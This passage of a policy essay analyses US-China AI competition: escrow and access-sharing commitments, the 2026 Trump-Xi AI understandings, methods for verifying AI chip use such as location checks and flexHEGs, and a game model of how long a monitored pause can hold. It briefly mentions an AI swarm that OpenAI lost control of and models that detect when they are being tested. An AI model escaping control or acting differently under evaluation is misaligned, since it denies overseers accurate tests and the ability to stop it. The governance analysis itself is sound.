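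Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could take soon, though each would be weak alone. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. This requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict partly as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed machines might involve no soldiers and be over in minutes. Congress could also remove the exceptions that let a president keep covert operations secret from most of its members. Even these steps might backfire, since new rules for AI weapons could lead China to think that such weapons were close.

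### Guarantees and escrow

A stronger promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would remove the option of domination. The United States might build AI that can't design decisive weapons, or that can but always refuses. If the guarantee worked, China would no longer have to worry about American intentions, present or future.

The practical obstacles are severe. Developers can't yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. China would have to check every advanced American system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. A harmless-looking research model could invent something that the army could use without further help from AI, or help build a successor with no restrictions. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.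 A weapon that switches off outside a certain area would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location.

Escrow is the most developed version of a reducible cost. A third party holds something valuable that the United States loses if it breaks its promise. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive United States could wait until after that date to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore propose a deposit that the United States can use but never gets back. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

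The deposit still has to be large enough that losing it would outweigh the gains from domination, but small enough for Congress to accept. A superpower might also take the chips back by force, but unless it did so at the same moment it attacked its rival, the host could destroy them first. In the model, the United States loses the deposit even if China attacks without provocation, which no American government would be likely to agree to.

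### When China is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to promise if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. But China has good reasons to doubt this. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in one strike, partly because nobody could test such an attack beforehand. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, cautions that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of an impossible weapon could still start a war.

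Suppose instead that China in this example sees an even chance that decisive dominance is possible and, if it is, an even chance that the United States will achieve it. The danger from waiting is then a quarter of what it was when China was certain of both. China would wait as long as it put the risk of American aggression at 80 per cent or less, up from 20 per cent. Promises of restraint would not need to be perfect, and they might have to last only until China caught up.

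### Promises to share access later

The United States could also promise China access to its best AI after winning the race. Mueller includes technology sharing among the inducements that might persuade a rival not to attack. In the example, if China expects access worth 10 should the United States prove restrained, it would accept a risk of aggression of up to about 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the offer. The offer therefore helps a little if China believes it.

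Whether China should believe a US promise to share AI after winning the race depends on what the United States would give up by keeping it. Suppose that, on a common scale, the United States would lose 5 by sharing medical and commercial AI, 100 by sharing models with military uses, and 20 in trust by breaking a promise. It would keep a promise to share medical and commercial AI but break a promise to share the military models. But China's main fear is military, and a supply of new medicines would not remove it. The access that the United States could most credibly promise would therefore do the least to prevent sabotage.

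Early access, as in Stafford and Trager's model, reduces both problems that Patell and Guest describe, because the laggard can still resume the race. Chips that begin a large training run only after every party approves would go further, because the winner could not decide alone. A pledge to share everything the day after victory has neither protection and would depend on whoever was president then.

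### The Trump and Xi understandings of 2026

The two governments have not publicly discussed any of these mechanisms. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the next round of talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump's administration.

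Xi visited Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The news site Arab48 noted that the fact sheet didn't specify how the channel would work, who would run it or which incidents it covered. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

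Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow down AI development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control.

The channel could still be useful in an emergency. If a swarm like the one OpenAI lost control of in July reached Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent a mistake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed with Vice Premier He Lifeng how the two countries could notify each other of such threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The channel would do less to stabilize a standoff based on sabotage, because a government that had secretly corrupted a rival's training run would be very unlikely to report it.

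The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That aim is broader and makes no mention of military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but added that "whoever wins SI wins".

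Bessent described the understanding in two ways. The version above covers any military decision, but later in the interview he limited it to a "major military operation", as The Straits Times also reports. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the second. Because there is no written text, each government can adopt the reading that suits it. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely pressed a button to approve it.

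Patell and Guest would class private assurances like this one as cheap talk, because a government gives up nothing by making them. Bessent's public account adds a small risk of embarrassment if the United States breaks its word. But a small penalty can be enough to keep a promise if neither side is much tempted to break it, and in peacetime both governments have their own reasons to keep a machine from starting a war. The temptation would grow for commanders on both sides in a fast-moving conflict, where waiting for a human to decide could lose a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

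Even if both sides kept a promise of human involvement, either could still seek dominance. An American president could comply fully while personally ordering a disarming strike that AI had planned, using weapons that AI had designed. The understanding also gave China no access to American technology. Bessent insisted in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the presidents met.

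Regular talks may be more valuable than this promise. Patell and Guest think repeated meetings help with the type shift problem, because each one gives a rival fresh evidence of what the current leaders want. Diplomats could use the next meetings to write down the Shenzhen understanding and decide which operations count as major. Liao suggests that they also work through concrete cases where an AI error might start or prolong a war.

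## How the use of AI chips can be checked

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the Shenzhen understanding. A limit on AI development would be easier to check, because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips that someone has to make, ship, house and power. A rival could try to find out how many chips there are and where, how much computing went into training a model, what kind of work the chips are doing, and which model they are running.

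### Counting and locating chips

In the simplest check, inspectors visit a data centre and compare serial numbers, usually from a random sample of servers, with the declared inventory. A sample of 30 would include at least one fake about 96 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of the servers were fake, but only about 26 per cent of the time if 1 per cent were.

The inspectors also have to recognise fake servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with dummies carrying the right labels and serial numbers, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work.

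Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner but matched only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. It was looking for large sites using public sources, so a government could do better. But satellites reliably find only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings.

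New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register every chip before it ships.

A chip can also show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled to Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 25 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so this method is harder to fool than GPS or internet addresses, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains. It can't locate a chip that is switched off.

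The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could have another device near the server respond in place of the missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald think location checks for exports could begin within about a year, using security features that chips already have. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought chips would probably need better protection before one state could rely on them to check another. Both judgements could be right, because a smuggler has far fewer resources than a government.

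### Checking what the chips do

Suppose an agreement bans training any model with more than 10^26 operations. Each data centre would log its work, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work to check the log. The centre would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run.

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a data centre with 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach the limit. If inspectors could account for 90 per cent of the centre's work, the remaining tenth would take almost eight years to reach it. But ten such centres could reach it in 290 days by pooling their unexplained work.

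Rerunning the work means showing someone the code, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did without needing a processor that both sides trusted, but it can't find undeclared chips.

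Logs could also be used to check whether AI companies are slowing down. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to record all its computing by type of work and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. They don't think the basic method could withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that error applied to all of a company's computing power, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000 of them.

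Inspectors can measure a chip's power use and memory traffic to tell what kind of work it is doing, since both differ between training a model and running one. Cloud companies offer similar tools for spotting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this classification as ready for use, while Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks checks on chip use still need a lot of research. The difference probably depends on who is being checked, since a state could work hard to disguise one kind of work as another.

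Physically limiting the connections between chips makes a large training run harder to disguise. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to anything outside it. The slow connections can carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a large training run. The limit would be less effective if developers learned to train with less communication between groups.

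To show which model is running, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and the chip signs a statement that the model in use matches it. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so a match proves that the developer deployed the same model that inspectors tested. The tests may still miss dangerous abilities, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

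| What inspectors check | Who has to trust whom | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Owners let inspectors in, and other countries trust them to spot fakes | In use |
| Location | Inspectors trust the key inside the chip | About a year away for exports, longer for checks between states |
| Training compute | Owners trust inspectors with their code, and inspectors trust the logs | Logging is possible now, but meters on the chip are still in development |
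| Kind of work | Inspectors trust that outside measurements reflect the real work | Usable with cooperative owners, unproven against a state |
| Which model is running | Users trust the chipmaker's keys | Basic security features exist, but may not withstand a state |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers 20 methods for governing AI chips. Most of those that are ready can monitor chips or control who uses them. The methods a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip and proof of how someone trained a model, are still in development.

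### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single device, called a flexHEG, that could carry out most of these checks. It adds a guarantee processor to each AI chip and seals both in an enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about it.

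Guarantee processors on thousands of chips can combine their records into one statement, for example that training a model took fewer than 10^26 operations. This lets the other side check whether the developer kept to the limit without revealing the exact figure or the code. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything. It could also blow thousands of tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

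The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run that omits agreed safety tests. The chip's owner or a group of states might have the power to change the rules. Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

Rivals would accept such a device only if they were sure that nobody had hidden a weakness in it. Publishing the design would help, but flaws in physical defences are hard to spot. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Duplication might raise the cost of the security from about 5 per cent of the chip's cost to about 10 per cent.

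Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a single compromised device. Sampling would therefore hinder a country that wanted to train a banned model, because it would need many compromised devices, but it would be unlikely to catch a thief, who might need only one to steal a model.

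In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed flexHEGs among the methods that most needed research funding. Until flexHEGs are ready, any agreement would have to rely mainly on inspectors and ordinary intelligence work.

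### How quickly a country can leave

FlexHEGs could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they are doing. A government that wants to leave can stop the reports and start a banned training run on all its chips the same day. Other countries notice when the next report doesn't arrive. The agreement therefore lasts only while each side prefers it to a renewed race.

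In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block banned work whatever their owner wants. A government that wanted to leave would have to defeat the protections on thousands of chips or build new data centres with unrestricted chips. This would make a breach nearly impossible. It would also ease Patell and Guest's worry that a government's intentions may change, because the limits would still apply under a new president.

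In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard's ability to resume the race keeps the leader in the deal. A ruleset could stop a country that keeps to it from resuming the race. If one country secretly freed its chips from the rules, the other would have to respond with chips that still obeyed them. A ruleset could include an emergency exit for such cases, but then a country could make a false accusation to use it.

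The United States and China haven't put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, so an agreement based on verification looks more realistic for them than enforced rules. Neither would have to give up control of its chips. Allies might accept enforced rules more readily, particularly if they got access to frontier models in return.

### Proof for the customer

A supplier wants proof that its customer is keeping to agreed limits, while the customer wants proof that it is getting the promised model with its full capabilities and that nobody can switch the model off.

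A signed fingerprint would let a French ministry check that its answers came from the same weights that American customers use, without sending thousands of test questions every month. The signed statement would also have to cover any filters and the amount of computing spent on each answer. The ministry would be relying on an American chipmaker's keys to verify an American AI company's claims, so a guarantee processor that France had helped design would be more convincing.

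To be sure of still having access next month, a customer needs a copy of the model on chips it controls, because no signed statement can prove that access will continue. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on particular flexHEG chips in another country. The recipient could use the model privately for as long as it liked, but couldn't copy it, change it or remove its safeguards. These restrictions would answer much of the developers' objection to letting customers hold weights.

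If the supplier still feared that the customer would misuse the model in a way the safeguards didn't prevent, it could require a new permit every month. That would reassure the supplier but alarm the customer, because a government could stop the renewals, as with the monthly keys discussed earlier. The copy would then no longer protect the ally in the earlier example, and the ally would again hedge whenever it thought the chance of continued supply was below two-thirds.

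An accidental or hidden off-switch would cause the same alarm. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* advises against letting one bloc design the guarantee processors for another, because a deliberate flaw in the permit system could let the designing bloc restrict the other's chips. Petrie and colleagues also keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

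One way to reassure the customer is to fix the rules in advance and have no permits. The chips would block certain uses automatically, but the supplier couldn't respond to a danger it discovered later, such as a new jailbreak. Another is to let several countries decide together whether to withhold a permit. That would protect a customer from one government's sudden change of policy, though the US government might be reluctant to let other countries vote on the use of American models. Petrie and his co-authors also list "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would keep running whatever happened. A hospital's work would be an obvious candidate if the chips could distinguish it from an attacker's.

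Longer permits may be the most practical compromise. If the supplier issued a four-month permit every month, the customer would always have at least three months' warning of a cut-off, which might be enough to move essential services to another model. The supplier would have to accept the risk of up to four months of misuse, so it would probably want shorter permits for its most dangerous models.

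### What inspections give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to check an agreement can endanger a country's security. A state may be willing to limit its weapons but not to let a rival see enough to confirm the limits, because the rival could use what it learned in an attack.

Checking how AI chips are used could also expose information that helps rivals. A complete list of data centres would help inspectors, but it would also show a rival where to carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Rerunning a training job to check it could reveal the methods behind a country's lead. Companies have similar worries, and Anthropic won't show its model architecture even to the evaluators it has invited in.

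FlexHEGs and delay-based location checks are attractive because they reveal less. A country can prove that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a server without giving the chip's address. But the methods that reveal the least are mostly the least developed. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that governments could rely on more access, such as physical inspections, while the technology matures. If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivals will be least willing to give this access, so the immature technology is a bigger obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China than to one among allies.

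Rivals could develop verification technology together before agreeing on any limits. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification one of the safer subjects for joint research. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States also shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Joint work on chips would need more care, because a partner could use it to plant a hidden weakness.

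### Whether compute is the right thing to watch

All these checks assume that dangerous AI requires a lot of computing power, but the research behind it often requires less. Scher cites a study of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster of that size.

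Promising ideas from small experiments often fail at larger scale, so researchers need big clusters to find out which ones work. Inspectors could therefore review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still invent a method on a few hidden chips, but would struggle to use it on a large monitored cluster without inspectors noticing.

Only five of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue involve monitoring how declared chips are used. Many of the others concern people and organisations. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects, and suggests rewarding whistleblowers as an American financial regulator does. The regulator has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. But once AI systems can do the research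 themselves, a secret project will need few people who might reveal it, so finding hidden chips will matter even more.

Chips are also easier to hide if developers can train one model across many sites. A developer could split 100,000 H100s across twenty sites, each drawing only about 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Exchanging data over long distances would make training somewhat less efficient, but a government trying to avoid detection might accept that.

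In December 2026, Anthropic provided the clearest evidence yet against limits based on the size of a single training run. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights started at 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered most of these models.

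IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. He still called computing power an important foundation of AI research.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depended on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, and the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then could cut this to about 10^26. On those guesses, a limit of 10^26 would still catch the strongest models, but only just.

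Other measures also have problems. OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with evidence of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Those measures are closer to the danger, but inspectors would need far more access to a company to check them.

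A limit on the total computing power that a country or company uses for AI research would probably work better than a limit on each training run. It would cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting one large run into several small ones. Better algorithms would still gradually weaken it.

If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 10^25 after two years to cover the same models. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 290 days while drawing only about 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the required computing shrinks, searches for hidden chips will fail first, while tracking new chips from the factory will keep working. Governments that might want an agreement they can check in a few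 years therefore have a good reason to start registering chips now, since inspectors would otherwise have to find them later.

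## How long a checked agreement can hold

An agreement to pause AI development may last only a year or two, even if inspectors can check it, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a pause could hold between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The length depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to act on its rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, the pause is meant to last 36 months, and both countries stop improving their AI but continue their safety research.

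### When cheating pays

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of the control, worth 2. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. In a catastrophe, countries lose the value of both survival and control, and these reductions still apply. A catastrophe becomes more likely as more countries develop AI.

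| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Inspections make the gain from advancing against a paused rival uncertain. If they expose a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own to get 1.0 rather than 0.6, which cuts the cheating country's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

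Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average rate per month at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. The chance that they miss it for a whole window of *w* months is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Cheating doesn't pay if

e<sup>−*mw*</sup> × 3.2 + (1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves e<sup>−*mw*</sup> × 2.2 ≤ 1.5, so *m* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, the minimum is about 0.032 discoveries a month. At that rate inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, but that is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

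Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by 27*m* in Gan's model. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so countries will accept monitoring only if *m* is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The *m* needed to deter cheating, 0.383/*w*, reaches that limit when the window *w* is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the inspections needed to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than a race.

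A government that wanted to be sure of catching a cheat would reach this limit much sooner. Holding the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent over 12 months would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Gan's agreement would therefore not satisfy such a government, though it suits governments that trust the other side to follow its incentives.

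Even when the window is long enough, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat should cheat as well. The calculation shows when an agreement could hold, but not whether the two governments would trust each other enough to keep it.

### Why the window shrinks

A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through what Gan calls diffusion, which is what it picks up from the leader, including by distillation. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap closes, so the last part of the progress comes mostly from the follower's own research.

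During the pause, the gap stays the same but the follower's computing power grows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years does its own research four times as fast as one that cheats on the first day.

Quadrupling the speed of the follower's own research cuts the catch-up time by about half, not by three-quarters, because diffusion gets no faster. A simpler formula in the paper, which holds speeds constant, illustrates this. It gives the catch-up time as ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 13 per cent. Quadrupling the follower's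 research speed lowers *u* to about 1 and the catch-up time to about five months. The full model, in which research also accelerates during the catch-up, gives 5.74 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
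| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on each country expects less from the agreement than from a race. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the agreement would leave each country with 0.70, compared with an expected 1.0 from a race.

A fixed inspection standard can also become useless without anyone relaxing it. A system that always found cheating within ten months would be adequate on the first day. By month 12, the follower would need only 8.6 months to cheat successfully, so the inspectors would report it too late. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing to a standard that tightens every few months.

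### What would buy more time

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | Month 10.9 |
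| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

Cheaper monitoring does the most to prolong the agreement. The limit of 31.8 months is set by the scheduled end of the pause at 36 months, because a follower that began cheating after 31.8 months would not catch up before the leader restarted. Work on the chip checks described earlier could therefore add about a year of restraint if it halved the cost of inspections. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause starting in 2035. Monitoring would have to keep getting cheaper during a pause that long.

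Gan also considers matched safety research. He supposes that the follower, which normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader, agrees to do as much safety research as the leader for as long as both sides comply. In a simulation of AI development, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, while the payoff from successful cheating stays at 3.2. This small improvement makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for inspections, so the agreement can hold for more than six months longer.

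Agreements between near equals are the hardest to start. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could start only if monitoring became much cheaper. Unequal prospects in a race can also shorten an agreement. If the leader expected 60 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only 2.9 months.

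All these dates depend on Gan's illustrative values. The simulation itself gives much more extreme risks, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3 per cent if both keep the full pause. At those risks, restarting would be so dangerous that a country that discovered cheating would rather wait, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Milder risks also shorten the agreement, because they make cooperation less valuable. When Gan lowers the chance that full-speed development causes a catastrophe from 75 to 25 per cent, the agreement lasts about three days.

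Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, which may exaggerate the temptation to cheat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack.

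### An extension: adding access to the game

Gan does not include any promise to share the leader's AI. In the extension used here, which is not in the paper and uses invented values, the leader offers the follower hosted access to its frozen frontier model. This adds 0.3 to the follower's payoff while both sides comply, but gives the follower no benefit after a breakout or in a race. Offering access does not reduce the leader's payoff.

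If the follower fully believes the promise, cooperation is worth 2.8 to it, so deterring it takes monitoring of only ln(2.2/1.8)/*w*, or about 0.20/*w*. The most monitoring that both countries will accept stays the same, because the leader still gains only 1.5 from cooperating. The critical window therefore falls to 0.20/0.056, or about 3.6 months.

More generally, let *q* be the follower's estimate of the probability that the leader will keep its promise. The critical window in months is then

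18 × ln(2.2/(1.5 + 0.3*q*))

where 18 is 27/1.5. With *q* at one half, the window is about 5.2 months. The table also varies the conditions attached to access. Its last column supposes that what the follower learns through access doubles the rate of diffusion during a secret advance. The dates for access come from Gan's catch-up equation, rounded to the nearest month.

| Access offered to the follower | Critical window (months) | Agreement holds until, if access doesn't speed catch-up | Agreement holds until, if access doubles diffusion |
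|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | Month 19 | – |
| Only while it complies, fully believed | 3.6 | Month 32 | Month 32 |
| Only while it complies, half believed | 5.2 | Month 27 | Month 21 |
| Until someone catches it cheating, fully believed | 5.9 | Month 23 | Month 16 |
| Whatever it does | 6.9 | Month 19 | Month 11 |

If access doesn't help the follower catch up, even a half-believed promise lets the agreement hold about eight months longer, compared with 13 for a fully believed one. This assumes that the follower averages over the possibilities. A government that planned for the worst would treat the promise as worthless, and the limit would return to month 19.

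The conditions on access matter as much as the follower's belief in the commitment. If the follower keeps its access whatever it does, all its payoffs rise by 0.3 and it has no more reason to comply than before. The fourth row is probably the most realistic, because a leader can't withdraw access over cheating it hasn't noticed. A follower that cheated secretly would keep using the leader's AI until inspectors caught it, as the laggard does in the extension of Stafford and Trager's model.

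The assumption that the leader loses nothing by giving access also matters. If the leader lost the 0.3 that the follower gained, cooperation would be worth only 2.2 to the leader, and its temptation to cheat would grow. Deterring the leader would then take a window of about 13.6 months. Gan gives the follower only 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, so the agreement could never start. The follower has to value access much more than the leader minds giving it, as it might with medical or commercial use of a model that the leader already sells.

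Access to the leader's model also doesn't restrain the leader. Gan's main example keeps the follower's time to respond fixed at 12 months for the whole pause. In a variant, the leader's secret programme also gets faster as its chips multiply. The agreement then fails at month 12.4 because the leader is the one tempted to cheat, so even a firm promise to give the follower access wouldn't make it last longer.

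### When access helps the follower catch up

In Gan's equations, a follower that simply used the leader's model for research would catch up only about six days sooner. At the start of the pause, its research would run about 14 per cent faster than with its own model, but this advantage would disappear as it caught up.

Learning from the model's answers could do more damage. If it doubled the rate of diffusion, the follower's catch-up time on the first day would fall from 12 months to about nine. A half-believed promise would then extend the agreement by only two months, and unconditional access would make it fail eight months earlier than no access would (last column of the table). The half-believed promise would help so little because doubt weakens the follower's incentive to comply without reducing how much it learns.

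In this framework, giving the follower the model's weights would be even worse, because it would close the capability gap immediately. Any secret advance would then put the follower ahead at once, and no finite amount of monitoring could deter it. Gan avoids this result for equal rivals by requiring a longer lead before a breakout counts as decisive. If that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement between equals could hold until month 12.4.

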